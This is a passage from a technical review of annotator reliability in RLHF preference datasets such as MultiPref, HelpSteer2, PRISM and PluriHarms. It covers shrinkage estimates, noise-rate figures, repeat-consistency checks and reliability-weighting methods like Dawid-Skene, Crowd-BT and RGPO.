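A large $Q$ doesn't mean that a few annotators are responsible, since moderate differences among all of them can also produce it. It helps to calculate how much of the disagreement the worst annotators could account for. Suppose ten of the 227 annotators are right only 40% of the time, everyone labels equally many pairs, and the overall average is 65%. Those ten produce 7.6% of the wrong labels. Removing them raises the average to only 66.2%, so a tail can exist and still explain very little of the disagreement.

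The ten worst annotators should be picked using one half of the pairs and scored on the other half. Those who did badly only by chance will score about 65% on the second half.

*VEATIC* (2023), a dataset of emotion ratings for videos, illustrates the last step. Its makers correlated each annotator's ratings with the average of everyone else's and found one person below their threshold of 0.2. Leaving this person out hardly changed the consensus ratings, which had a correlation of 0.999 with the originals. They kept the annotator because the unusual ratings might be a legitimate alternative view.

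Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, used a different baseline for PluriHarms, in which people rate from 0 to 100 how harmful it would be to answer a prompt. They scored each annotator's inconsistency on a theme, such as privacy, by dividing the variation in the annotator's ratings on that theme by the variation in random sets of the same size drawn from their other ratings. They required at least five ratings per theme. The baseline avoids mistaking use of the whole scale for inconsistency, but real differences in harm between prompts on the same theme still count as inconsistency. In a model with 97 annotators, the variance in scores was 0.008 between annotators and 0.036 between themes, with a residual of 0.026. Annotators therefore accounted for about 11% of the total, and the scores did not split into a good and a bad group.

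### Annotators with few labels and annotators with thousands

Someone who got 7 out of 20 right and someone who got 70 out of 200 both score 0.35, but the second score is much better evidence. Partial pooling, also known as shrinkage, takes this into account. With $n$ labels, a raw score $a$ and a group average $m$, the adjusted score is

$$\hat a = \frac{n a + k m}{n + k}.$$

This is equivalent to giving each annotator $k$ extra labels of average quality. The right $k$ depends on how much the annotators' true accuracies vary, which can be estimated by subtracting the variance due to chance from the observed variance. With 20 labels each and an average accuracy of $m = 0.65$, chance alone gives a standard deviation of 0.107. If the observed standard deviation is 0.118, the true accuracies have a standard deviation of about 0.05, since $0.118^2 - 0.107^2 \approx 0.05^2$. This gives $k = m(1-m)/0.05^2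 - 1$, which is 90. The estimate for the annotator with 7 out of 20 rises from 0.35 to 0.60, while the estimate for the one with 70 out of 200 rises only to 0.44. If the observed spread is no larger than chance would produce, every annotator's estimate is set to the average.

The first annotator could still have been guessing, despite the shrunken estimate. The formula assumes that true accuracies cluster around a single average, so it would also give 0.60 to someone who answered by tossing a coin and got 7 out of 20 right.

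Label counts are often very uneven. The 170 annotators of *Hotter and Colder* (2025), a dataset of Icelandic blog comments, gave an average of 113.7 labels each, but the median was only 27.5, so the less active half supplied at most 12% of the labels. *You Are What You Annotate* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) assembled eight datasets with annotator IDs, and in four of them a small group did most of the labelling. One of the four is close in form to a preference dataset. Its 1,059 annotators judged which of two texts was funnier, averaging 133 judgments each. Another of the eight datasets had only three annotators, one of whom labelled just six examples.

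This unevenness affects the test in two ways. First, an annotator who labelled most of the pairs largely determines the majority labels used to score everyone else. If that person interprets the instructions unusually, careful annotators will look unreliable.

Second, the pooled fit gives each label equal weight, whereas a histogram of reliability usually gives each annotator equal weight. Twenty poor annotators with ten labels each would form a visible tail in a histogram of MultiPref annotators, but their 200 labels make up less than 0.5% of the data. One poor annotator with 5,000 labels would add only one person to the histogram but account for 12% of the data. The histogram is therefore worth drawing twice, once with annotators counted equally and once with them weighted by number of labels. The choice doesn't always matter. When Ghafouri and colleagues averaged rating differences both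 ways for a small set of inconsistent cases, the results differed by less than a point in each category.

### The low scorers in MultiPref and HelpSteer2

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, estimated each annotator's reliability from MultiPref's helpfulness labels, which can be A, B or a tie. For each of the three labels, they estimated how often the annotator chose it when it was the inferred correct label, then averaged the three rates to get a score. The mean score was 0.646. Most annotators scored between 0.5 and 0.8, with a long tail below 0.4.

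The baseline for this score is one third, which is what someone who picks among the three labels at random gets on average. Someone who always says A also scores one third, with rates of 100%, 0% and 0%. An annotator who never calls a tie but is otherwise perfect gets 0.67, barely above the mean, so the score partly measures how willing people are to call ties.

Luck also affects this score more than ordinary accuracy. Suppose the correct labels on an annotator's 20 pairs are 12 As, 6 Bs and 2 ties. A third of the score then depends on how the annotator labels the two ties. If the annotator has a 65% chance of being right on each pair, the chance of scoring below 0.4 is 4.6%, compared with 0.6% for ordinary accuracy. Among 227 such annotators, about ten would score below 0.4, compared with one or two for ordinary accuracy.

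Huang and colleagues attribute the tail mainly to annotators who labelled very few pairs. They are probably right, but they don't report how many labels these annotators gave or what the distribution looks like without them, so it is unclear whether any of the tail would remain.

Annotators in the main group probably differ from each other, but the histogram from Huang and colleagues doesn't establish this on its own. If everyone had 184 labels and an accuracy of 65%, about 95% of the scores would fall between 0.58 and 0.72 by chance, a much narrower range than Huang and colleagues found. With 45 labels each, the range would be 0.51 to 0.79, about what they found. The median annotator in MultiPref would have roughly 45 labels if its labels were distributed as unevenly as those in the Icelandic dataset.

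For HelpSteer2, Huang and colleagues report scores from 0.479 to 0.699, with a mean of 0.617, for six "annotators". HelpSteer2 has no annotator IDs, so they used each annotation's position in the list for its sample instead. The first "annotator" is whoever came first on each sample, and may be hundreds of people. Each score is based on so many labels that the differences are too large to be luck, but they are differences between positions. One possible reason is that only some samples have a fourth or later annotation. If those samples were the contested ones, the later positions would score lower no matter who filled them. Huang and colleagues' profiles are compatible with this explanation, since the first three positions resemble one another and the last three do not. They acknowledge that the positions don't identify individuals, but argue that the positions still capture useful differences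 in labelling. This may be true for training, but the range of scores is not evidence for or against a tail of individual annotators.

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, found a low-reliability tail among the same 227 MultiPref annotators by another method. They trained a language model on the labels and, during training, estimated the probability that each label was correct. An annotator's reliability is a running average of these probabilities. They tried starting reliabilities of 0.80, 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99 with each of two base models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. In all eight combinations, most annotators' reliabilities ended up close to 1 and some far lower.

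This makes it unlikely that the starting value created the tail. It doesn't rule out luck, because all eight runs used the same labels. An annotator who happened to get ten unusually hard pairs would have had the same ten pairs in every run.

In the main experiments by Cao and colleagues, each update to the running average keeps 90% of the old value and takes 10% from the new labels. After five updates, 59% of the estimate still comes from the starting value, which protects annotators with few labels from extreme scores. This is a reason to take this tail more seriously than the one Huang and colleagues found. But older labels also lose weight with each update. If each update contains one label from the annotator, the estimate is about as noisy as an average of 19 labels, even for someone who gave a thousand.

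Cao and colleagues checked their estimates against known reliabilities and found a close match, but they simulated only one or two annotators, each with a full copy of a large dataset, so the check doesn't cover annotators with 20 labels. They also don't report label counts for the MultiPref annotators or compare the tail with what chance would produce.

The normal range of scores also differs between the two studies. Most of the same 227 people score between 0.5 and 0.8 in one and close to 1 in the other. This is partly because Huang and colleagues count ties, and probably also because Cao and colleagues compare the labels with a model that was trained on them. A cutoff such as 0.4 is therefore meaningful only for a particular scoring method. MultiPref comes with annotator IDs and four labels per pair, so running the shuffling test on it would be straightforward.

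### Why a high noise rate is not a heavy tail

Papers on robust training often begin with an estimate of how many labels in a dataset are wrong. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, give figures for five datasets:

| Dataset | Source of labels | Samples | Flagged as noisy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and a language model | 118,251 | 1.44% |
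| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | Language model | 97,816 | 6.09% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 38.97% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 47.77% |

HelpSteer is the predecessor of HelpSteer2. The figures come from Cleanlab, a software library that flags a label when a classifier that was not trained on that example assigns a high enough probability to a different label. A flag may reflect an annotator's mistake, a classifier error or an unusual preference.

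Part of the gap between the datasets may come from what counts as a sample. Pan and colleagues work with single answers instead of pairs. Their 321,600 samples for HH-RLHF are exactly twice the 160,800 pairs in its training set, which suggests that each answer counts once, as either chosen or rejected. A good answer can then be labeled as rejected because it lost to a better one. If annotators never made mistakes and the two answers in each pair were independent in quality, both answers would be better than the median in a quarter of the pairs and worse than the median in another quarter. One answer in each of these pairs would have a label that doesn't match its quality, so a perfect judge of single answers would disagree with 25% of the labels even though every comparison was correct.

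Other estimates differ. *Two Minds Better Than One* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work that puts the share of corrupted pairs at 20 to 40% in open datasets generally and 20 to 30% in HH-RLHF. Even an exact figure would be an average over all labels, so it wouldn't show whether the errors are concentrated in a few annotators or spread evenly among them.

A high noise rate is harder to attribute to a few annotators than a low one. If 227 people label equally many pairs, ten of them supply 4.4% of the labels, so they could not produce a noise rate of 39% even if they got every label wrong. Annotators who chose at random would be wrong only half the time, so they would have to supply 78% of the labels to produce that rate alone. But eight of the 227 always choosing the wrong answer would produce a rate of 3.5%, close to HelpSteer's 3.6%.

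The question doesn't apply to some of these datasets. UltraFeedback's labels come from GPT-4, and SHP's come from Reddit users' votes on each other's comments, so neither has individual human annotators to rank. Ordinary Bradley-Terry noise can also be large, as in the simulation where it alone changed a third of the labels.

Zhang, Jing and colleagues suggest estimating the noise rate by having experts or a stronger language model relabel a random 5% of the data. For MultiPref this would be about 2,100 labels, enough to estimate the overall rate to within two percentage points. But it would average only about nine labels per annotator, too few to identify a tail. Relabelling 50 pairs from each of the 40 busiest annotators would take about as many labels and would test the annotators who most affect the pooled fit.

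## Telling a mistake from a differing judgment

An annotator who often disagrees with the others may be careless or may want something different from an answer, and a low reliability score doesn't distinguish between the two. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), a paper on disagreement in language data, defines an error as a label given for an invalid reason, such as sloppiness, a misread instruction or an interface fault. But a preference pair records only the annotator's choice, not the reason for it.

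Extra information sometimes exposes a mistake. In *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026), answers also have quality grades such as "normal" and "good". The researchers delete a label as an error if the chosen answer has the lower grade, and treat other conflicts as real ambiguity. This makes sense if the same person gave the grades and made the choice. If other people did the grading, the rule deletes labels from anyone who disagrees with the graders.

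### Guessing the reason from the answers

*Diverging Preferences* looks for reasons for disagreement in the answers themselves. It collects the pairs on which annotators disagreed and at least one had more than a slight preference. These made up 39% of MultiPref, where four people compare each pair, and 24% of HelpSteer2, where three to five people score each answer from 1 to 5. The HelpSteer2 annotations are from before its makers removed the most disputed samples. The paper lists ten causes in four classes, based on a reading of 100 of these pairs from each dataset. One pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

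| Class | Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Prompt has several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Limits of the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
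| Refusals | Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes or garbled text in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Differences in answer length are the most common cause of disagreement. In one MultiPref example, a user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and the two answers are 356 and 53 words long. To check the categories, three of the researchers coded 50 more pairs from each dataset and reached moderate agreement, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58.

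They conclude that most disagreement comes from individual taste rather than annotator error. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* cites the same study as showing that pure annotation error explains fewer than 25% of the disagreements. The table doesn't support that number. Its last row counts mistakes in the answers, such as invented facts, and no row counts wrong clicks. The last row includes cases where an annotator overlooked an invented fact, which is an annotator error, and cases where an annotator noticed it and still preferred that answer, which is not.

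Almost any two answers differ in length or format, so a reader looking for the cause of a split would find one even if an annotator had just clicked the wrong answer. Coding some unanimous pairs in the same way would show how common these differences are when annotators agree, but the researchers coded only split pairs.

Counting split pairs doesn't separate mistakes from differing judgments either. If four annotators with identical tastes each misjudged a random 10% of pairs, they would split on 34% of pairs but divide two against two on only about 5%. Many more even splits than that would need another explanation, such as dissent or many close calls.

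### Reward models and judges don't sort it out

Reward differences contained almost no information about which pairs people disagreed on when *Diverging Preferences* tested pooled reward models. It trained Bradley-Terry models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and measured the chance that a random split pair had a smaller reward difference than a random pair with high agreement. Guessing would give 0.5. The models trained on majority labels scored 0.46 on MultiPref and 0.48 on HelpSteer2, and those trained on every label scored 0.44 and 0.49.

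With majority labels this is unsurprising, because a 3–1 vote and a 4–0 vote become the same label. Training on every label preserves the difference, but four labels per pair are very little to learn from, and the model probably predicts most of the reward difference from similar pairs. The model trained on every label also became less confident about all pairs, including those with high agreement. On those pairs in MultiPref, its average predicted preference for the better-scoring answer fell from 79% to 67%.

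Models that predict a distribution of rewards for each answer did somewhat better. One that predicts a mean and a variance scored 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, and one that predicts the full distribution of HelpSteer2's 1-to-5 scores reached 0.65. Such models could help pick out contentious pairs for review, but they can't identify which of the disagreeing annotators are mistaken.

A language model judge is also poor at telling mistakes from differing judgments. The judge in the same study picked a winner on 74% of split MultiPref pairs, about as often as on pairs with high agreement (73%). On split pairs where one answer complied with a request and the other refused, it favoured the complying answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. If someone relabelled a dataset with this judge and counted every mismatch as an error, annotators who prefer refusals would look unreliable.

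### Asking the same person twice

Suppose again that 70 of 100 annotators choose A and 30 choose B, and that each sees the pair again a week later, having forgotten it. The table gives the expected result for each of the four groups that could have produced this split.

| The annotators | B-choosers who choose B again | All who repeat their choice | Variance of $p_u$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All find A a little better and choose with Bradley-Terry noise | 30% | 58% | 0 |
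| All find A far better but click wrongly 30% of the time | 30% | 58% | 0 |
| 40 always choose A, 60 toss a coin | 50% | 70% | 0.06 |
| 70 firmly prefer A, 30 firmly prefer B | 100% | 100% | 0.21 |

Asking annotators to label a pair again can identify firm dissent, which a single round of labels can't. If their answers vary, the pair may be a close call or they may often click wrongly, and repeating easier pairs can show which. Under Bradley-Terry noise, an annotator repeats their choice 61% of the time at a reward difference of 1 and 91% of the time at a difference of 3. An annotator who clicks wrongly 30% of the time repeats their choice only about 58% of the time, even on obvious pairs. A test of carelessness should therefore use pairs with a clear difference, because careful annotators also give inconsistent answers on close ones.

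The last column measures how much annotators differ in $p_u$, the probability that an annotator of type $u$ chooses A. From anonymous labels, we can learn only the average of $p_u$, which is 0.7 for all four groups. With two labels from each person, we can also learn how often people choose A both times, which is the average of $p_u^2$. The variance of $p_u$ is this second average minus the square of the first, which for the firm group is $0.7 - 0.49 = 0.21$.

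Shirali and colleagues proved that this limit on anonymous data applies to any estimator that minimizes an average loss over the data, which covers most practical training methods. No such estimator can consistently estimate how much reward differences vary between annotators unless the data contain some information about who gave which label. When labels are linked to annotators, they divide the variance of $p_u$ by the squared slope of the logistic curve at the average reward difference, which gives an approximate variance $V$ on the reward scale.

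Their method trains a model to predict the joint outcome of two comparisons by one annotator, then applies the model to a comparison matched with itself, so no one has to label the same pair twice. In principle annotator IDs are enough, but without any repeated labels the result is an extrapolation. The variance also includes more than dissent, since the coin-tossers in the table raise it to 0.06 although they have no preference.

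Knowing $V$ makes it possible to correct DPO. With the usual margin $m$, the predicted probability changes from $\sigma(m)$ to

$$\sigma(m) + \frac{\alpha}{2}\,\sigma''(m)\,V,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. In a simulation with three equally common types, ordinary DPO favoured compromise answers although answers suited to the two outer types had the higher average reward. With $\alpha = 1$, the value the theory recommends, the corrected version already favoured the latter.

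### Why the exact method uses only unanimous pairs

Suppose a dataset has a label from each of $K$ types of annotator on every pair, and type $u$ has reward difference $d_u$. Because $\sigma(d)/\sigma(-d) = e^d$, the odds of a unanimous A against a unanimous B are

$$\frac{P(\text{all choose A})}{P(\text{all choose B})} = \prod_{u=1}^{K} \frac{\sigma(d_u)}{\sigma(-d_u)} = e^{d_1 + \dots + d_K}.$$

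The unanimous pairs therefore determine the sum of the reward differences, and dividing by $K$ gives the average. Shirali and colleagues use this to define a loss that equals $-\log\sigma(Km)$ on unanimous pairs and zero on all others. Given enough data, minimizing this loss recovers the best policy for the average reward.

Learning only from pairs on which all annotator types agree takes a great deal of data. If three types have reward differences of 2, 2 and −3, all three choose A 3.7% of the time and all three choose B 1.4% of the time. The ratio is $e^1$, which matches the summed reward difference of 1, but 95% of the labels go unused. Shirali and colleagues proved that with more than three types, any loss that trains the policy directly and recovers the right answer must ignore pairs on which the types disagree. (The proof assumes Bradley-Terry annotators and a loss that depends on the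 text only through the policy and the reference model.) They suggest fitting a reward model for each type and averaging the results, which uses all the labels but takes more compute to train.

One experiment tested the unanimous-pairs loss on HH-RLHF with simulated annotators who preferred long, short or medium-length text. A reward model's agreement with the true average reward rose from 89.6% to 93.9%, and DPO's rose from 67.4% to 71.7%. However, the simulated labels for each pair were redrawn until all three types of annotator agreed, so no pairs were lost, which isn't possible with real people who firmly disagree.

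This derivation does not justify the common practice of discarding disputed pairs as noise, because it needs one label from every type. If $n$ annotators are instead drawn at random from the population, the odds of a unanimous A against a unanimous B are $(p/(1-p))^n$, where $p$ is the pooled share choosing A. These odds depend only on $p$ and $n$, so keeping only unanimous pairs adds no information beyond the pooled fit.

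Grades offer another way to measure variation. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, give each answer a mean reward and a spread. Comparisons alone can't determine both, for the same reason that they can't determine the noise scale, but grading answers against two quality thresholds can. For example, suppose "acceptable" is at 0, "good" is at 1, and opinions are normally distributed. If 84% of people find an answer acceptable and 16% find it good, its mean and spread are both 0.5. If those shares are 60% and 40%, the mean is still 0.5, but the spread is about 2.

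Fang and colleagues took their grades from other reward models and language-model judges, so their experiments don't test how well the method works with grades from people. A large spread could also come from either divided opinion or careless grading, and the method doesn't distinguish between the two.

### People who have no opinion to repeat

Sometimes an annotator has no preference and answers only because the task requires it, so the label is neither a mistake nor a judgment. Ghafouri and colleagues take this idea from survey researchers, who call such answers non-attitudes. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave nearly unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart.

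A constructed preference is one that a person assembles on the spot from whatever seems important. Psychologists have found people who choose A over B and then give B the higher score, and people who react differently to "90% survival" and "10% mortality". Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such answers carry some information. If someone picks A in 75% of contexts, they have a weak preference for A, and training on it is defensible. Such answers become a problem when they depend on something the reward model shouldn't learn, such as the wording or the order of presentation.

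They propose four checks:

- Repeat: does the annotator give the same answer to the same item on another occasion?
- Framing: does the answer survive a change of wording that leaves the meaning alone?
- Order: does it survive swapping the two answers?
- Cross-item: does the annotator take a coherent position across different items that involve the same value?

Failed repeats have been associated mainly with non-attitudes, and failed framing checks with constructed preferences. The checks work best together, because an annotator who always clicks the left-hand answer passes every repeat but fails every check that swaps the two answers.

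### Repeated ratings in PRISM and PluriHarms

Most preference datasets contain too few repeats for these checks. Ghafouri and colleagues used two that have some, PRISM and PluriHarms, both with ratings out of 100. They compared each person's ratings of similar prompts and called a pair inconsistent if the ratings differed by 15 points or more. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (35.7%) in PluriHarms. The median annotator was inconsistent on 56.4% of their pairs in PRISM and 36.7% in PluriHarms. They conclude that inconsistency is routine rather than limited to a few unreliable people.

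These rates probably overstate the problem, because the similarity score compares prompts rather than answers. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM, 135 had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical answers, and only 44 of those had answers from the same model. Where the answers differed, the different scores may just reflect that difference.

The 56.4% median is also hard to reconcile with the overall rate of 19.9%. It probably comes from a much larger pool of 43,933 PRISM pairs, for which an appendix gives a rate of 54.9%. PRISM annotators often scored several models' answers to one prompt. If the pool includes pairs of such answers, a gap of 15 points could just mean that one answer was better.

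PluriHarms has a similar problem. Its 673 pairs of ratings come from only seven pairs of prompts, and in four of those, one prompt is supposed to be more harmful than the other. By the more detailed classification in the appendix, about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" cases are ones where the annotator rated the more harmful prompt more than 15 points higher, as they should have.

The remaining evidence comes from only three pairs of prompts, but it is harder to dismiss. The prompts in each pair meant the same thing, yet 29% of people's ratings differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to the same request worded differently.

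Ghafouri and colleagues examined the 44 cases in PRISM in which the prompt, answer and model were identical, and classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as failures of the rating process and 1 as a real but unsettled view. In one case, someone wrote "Hello", the model greeted them and offered help, and the same annotator rated this reply 10, 50 and 100. Another annotator gave 87 and then 54 to a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, and one could see that answer as balanced or as evasive. A third gave 47 and 1 to an answer that only repeated the prompt, and the 47 looks like a mistake.

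The sorting depends on judgment. Ghafouri and colleagues called a case a non-attitude when they couldn't think of a preference that would explain it, so it is unsurprising that all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings, ended up in that category. They also selected cases for being inconsistent, so the 57% share of non-attitudes applies only to inconsistent ratings. They don't report how often people rated an identical item consistently.

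All of this concerns ratings. Comparisons may be more stable, because an annotator who feels generous one day may add 20 points to both answers and still prefer the same one. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that comparing two concrete answers is sometimes more direct than rating them, and that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better.

### Removing inconsistent annotators can remove a point of view

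Ghafouri and colleagues also filtered the inconsistent annotators out of PluriHarms, which changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of annotators gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average, and the correlation between inconsistency and mean harm rating was −0.65.

Ghafouri and colleagues consider this a bias because unstable judgments make the pooled data more permissive. But the same results could also arise because their filter removed people with a more permissive and more discriminating view. They filtered by the within-theme scores described earlier, not by repeats, so a person who finds some privacy questions harmless and others dangerous looks less consistent than one who rates them all as harmful. Repeated items could distinguish the two explanations, because people with a discriminating view would give the same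 ratings again.

In a simulation that drew five annotators per prompt, using only the consistent half changed 17 verdicts and using only the inconsistent half changed 11. Removing annotators at random would also change some verdicts, but there is no comparison with a random half, so it is unclear how many of these changes are related to consistency. Ghafouri and colleagues also did not train reward models to see whether filtering improves them, which they call an open question.

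Screening annotators for consistency in advance looks unpromising. Age, education, income, politics, religion and several psychological measures explained almost none of the variation in how inconsistent people were. To find out whether an annotator is consistent, researchers have to test that annotator's labels.

### Changes in an annotator during the work

A person's judgments may also change over a working day, or over months of reading distressing material. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that strained annotators may prefer answers that offer immediate sympathy and validation. If a share $f$ of the labels comes from strained annotators, and the strain raises their chance of choosing A by $\delta$, the share of all labels that favor A rises by $f\delta$.

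With $f = 20\%$ and $\delta = 15$ percentage points, an even split becomes 53 to 47. The fitted reward difference is only 0.12, but with $\beta = 0.1$ it multiplies the policy's odds of giving A by 3.3. Collecting more labels under the same conditions doesn't help, because the errors are all in the same direction.

This is a hypothesis, because the evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer no direct evidence that strain has affected preference labels. They propose a test that needs only timestamps and annotator IDs, which is to check for drift within working sessions after accounting for the topic, the model version and any change in the guidelines. Finding no drift would weaken the hypothesis.

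A repeat check should show the annotator the same item in a different session. Someone who is tired at both 4 and 5 o'clock may give the same answer both times and a different one the next morning.

### A rule for deciding, and whom it misses

For an annotator who often disagrees with the rest, these checks can be put in order:

1. Look first at pairs with a checkable answer, such as one where a response merely repeats the prompt. Wrong choices here are mistakes, whatever the annotator's tastes.
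2. Show about 20 clear pairs again in a later session, with the two answers swapped. If the annotator agrees with their earlier choices only about half the time, or keeps choosing the same side of the screen, give the labels little or no weight.
3. If the choices are stable, see whether the disagreements follow a pattern that also holds on new pairs, such as a liking for short answers. A stable pattern is a minority judgment, so keep the labels at full weight.
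4. If the choices are stable on some topics only, decide topic by topic.
5. If there are no repeats, treat the cause as unknown and don't remove anyone merely for disagreeing.

Twenty repeats work fairly well for the second step. If passing requires at least 15 matching choices, about 2% of annotators who choose at random would pass. About 14% of those who mislabel one item in ten would fail, so someone should review a failure before deleting data. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend 15 to 20 repeats per person, with at least 20 other items in between. They estimate the extra cost at 5% when each annotator labels 2,000 items. For an annotator with only 200 labels, 20 repeats would add 10%.

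The rule fails when annotators interpret the criteria differently. Suppose the guidelines ask for the more helpful answer, and one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Each will repeat their own answers next week, in either order and under any wording, and show a coherent pattern across items, so both will pass every consistency check despite answering different questions. If the guidelines defined the word, one of them has misread the instructions, and all of that person's labels may be wrong. If the guidelines left it open, both sets of labels are valid and the question needs rewriting. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest comparing how different groups respond to individual items and interviewing 10 to 20 annotators about what they think the criteria mean.

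## Weighting annotators by estimated reliability

One way to handle unreliable annotators is to estimate how often each one is right and weight their labels accordingly. Preference data have no answer key, so both the right answers and the annotators' reliabilities must be estimated from the same labels. Statisticians developed a way to do this in the 1970s, and two recent training methods, RGPO and RE-PO, apply the idea to language models. Both methods treat disagreement as error, and if an annotator disagrees consistently enough, their labels count as evidence for the opposite choice.

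### Estimating reliability without an answer key

In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) wanted to estimate how often doctors make errors when taking patients' histories, without knowing the patients' true responses. Their model assumes that each item $i$ has one unobserved true label. Each annotator $j$ has a confusion matrix $C^{(j)}$, whose entry $C^{(j)}_{tk}$ is the probability of giving label $k$ when the true label is $t$. The share of items with true label $t$ is $\rho_t$.

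The algorithm alternates between two steps. The first treats the confusion matrices as known and computes the probability $g_{it}$ that item $i$ has true label $t$, given the labels $y_{ij}$ from its annotators:

$$g_{it} = \frac{\rho_t \prod_j C^{(j)}_{t,\,y_{ij}}}{\sum_{t'} \rho_{t'} \prod_j C^{(j)}_{t',\,y_{ij}}}.$$

The second treats these probabilities as known and re-estimates everything else by counting:

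$$C^{(j)}_{tk} = \frac{\sum_i g_{it}\,\mathbf{1}[y_{ij}=k]}{\sum_i g_{it}}, \qquad \rho_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_{it}.$$

The sums for $C^{(j)}$ run over the items that annotator $j$ labelled. A common starting point sets $g_{it}$ to the share of votes for $t$. The algorithm is an example of expectation-maximization (EM), which Dawid and Skene called "slow but sure". No round lowers the likelihood of the data, but the algorithm can settle on a local optimum.

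Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, give an example with two possible labels, where 20% of items are truly 1 and 80% are truly 2. Three annotators label one item:

| Annotator | Label given | Chance of this label if the truth is 1 | Chance if the truth is 2 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 1.9 to 1 for label 1 |
| Second | 1 | 0.65 | 0.30 | 2.2 to 1 for label 1 |
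| Third | 2 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 8 to 1 for label 2 |

Label 1 has the majority, but its probability is only 11%, partly because label 2 is four times as common. Even if the labels were equally common, the third annotator would outweigh the other two by about 2 to 1.

If an annotator's labels don't depend on the truth, their likelihood ratio is 1 and they have no effect on the estimate. In a two-label task, an annotator who is always wrong is as informative as one who is always right, because the algorithm can reverse their labels. Passonneau and Carpenter warn that the model can't recover the truth if too many annotators are like this, though they saw none in their own datasets.

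### Crowd-BT and the mirror image

Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, extended the idea to comparisons. Their model, Crowd-BT, replaces the confusion matrix with a single reliability $\eta_u$, the probability that annotator $u$ agrees with the true preference. The Bradley-Terry model supplies the probability that A is truly preferred, so

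$$P(u \text{ chooses } A) = \eta_u\,\sigma(d) + (1-\eta_u)\,\sigma(-d).$$

When $\eta_u = 1$, this is the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. When $\eta_u = 0.5$, the probability is one half whatever the rewards are, so the annotator's labels do not affect the estimated rewards. When $\eta_u = 0$, a choice of A counts as a choice of B by an annotator with $\eta_u = 1$. Chen and colleagues present this reversal as an advantage because it recovers information from annotators who are malicious or misunderstood the criteria.

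The test of Crowd-BT used simulated annotators of varying quality. Ten annotators labelled each of 400 pairs drawn from 100 items. Accuracy is the share of item pairs that the fitted ranking orders correctly.

| Average $\eta$ | Bradley-Terry | Crowd-BT, everyone starts at $\eta = 1$ | Crowd-BT, starting from five known answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
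| 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.90 |
| 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.88 |

In the last two rows, most annotators are usually wrong, and Crowd-BT returns almost the exact reverse of the correct ranking unless it starts from each annotator's score on five pairs with known answers. In the formula, changing the sign of every $d$ and replacing every $\eta_u$ with $1-\eta_u$ leaves the probability of every label unchanged, so a ranking and its reverse fit the data equally well. The starting assumption that most annotators are good determines which one Crowd-BT returns. Known answers can also determine this, but someone has to decide what they are, which is easy for arithmetic but hard for questions such as whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift.

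The gain on real data was small. Chen and colleagues had 624 people make 12,728 comparisons of reading difficulty among 491 documents. Crowd-BT ordered 69.8% of document pairs correctly, against 68.2% for plain Bradley-Terry with the same regularization. It also rated about half the annotators as perfect, but annotators had given only 20 labels each on average, few enough for an estimate to reach its upper limit by chance. Crowd-BT is still used as a baseline, for instance in *Who can we trust?* (2026), which weights AI judges instead of people.

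### RGPO: infer the labels, then train

Huang and colleagues apply the Dawid-Skene algorithm to preference pairs, with ties as a third label. Their method, Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO), runs the algorithm before training, drops every pair whose most probable label is a tie, and trains on the rest using the inferred labels.

It also weights each pair by how far its reliable annotators agree. Leaving out tie votes, let $P$ be the share of votes for A, with each vote counted in proportion to the annotator's reliability score. The agreement is

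$$s = 1 + P\log_2 P + (1-P)\log_2(1-P),$$

which is 1 for a unanimous vote and 0 for an even split. RGPO multiplies the pair's DPO loss by $\tfrac12(\tanh(s/\lambda)+1)$, with $\lambda = 1$ by default. With four equally reliable annotators, the weight is 0.88 for a 4–0 vote, 0.59 for 3–1 and 0.50 for 2–2. A tied vote thus still counts for more than half as much as a unanimous one. Four MultiPref annotators split evenly over two answers about how to keep food warm, for example, and RGPO declared answer A the winner and kept the pair.

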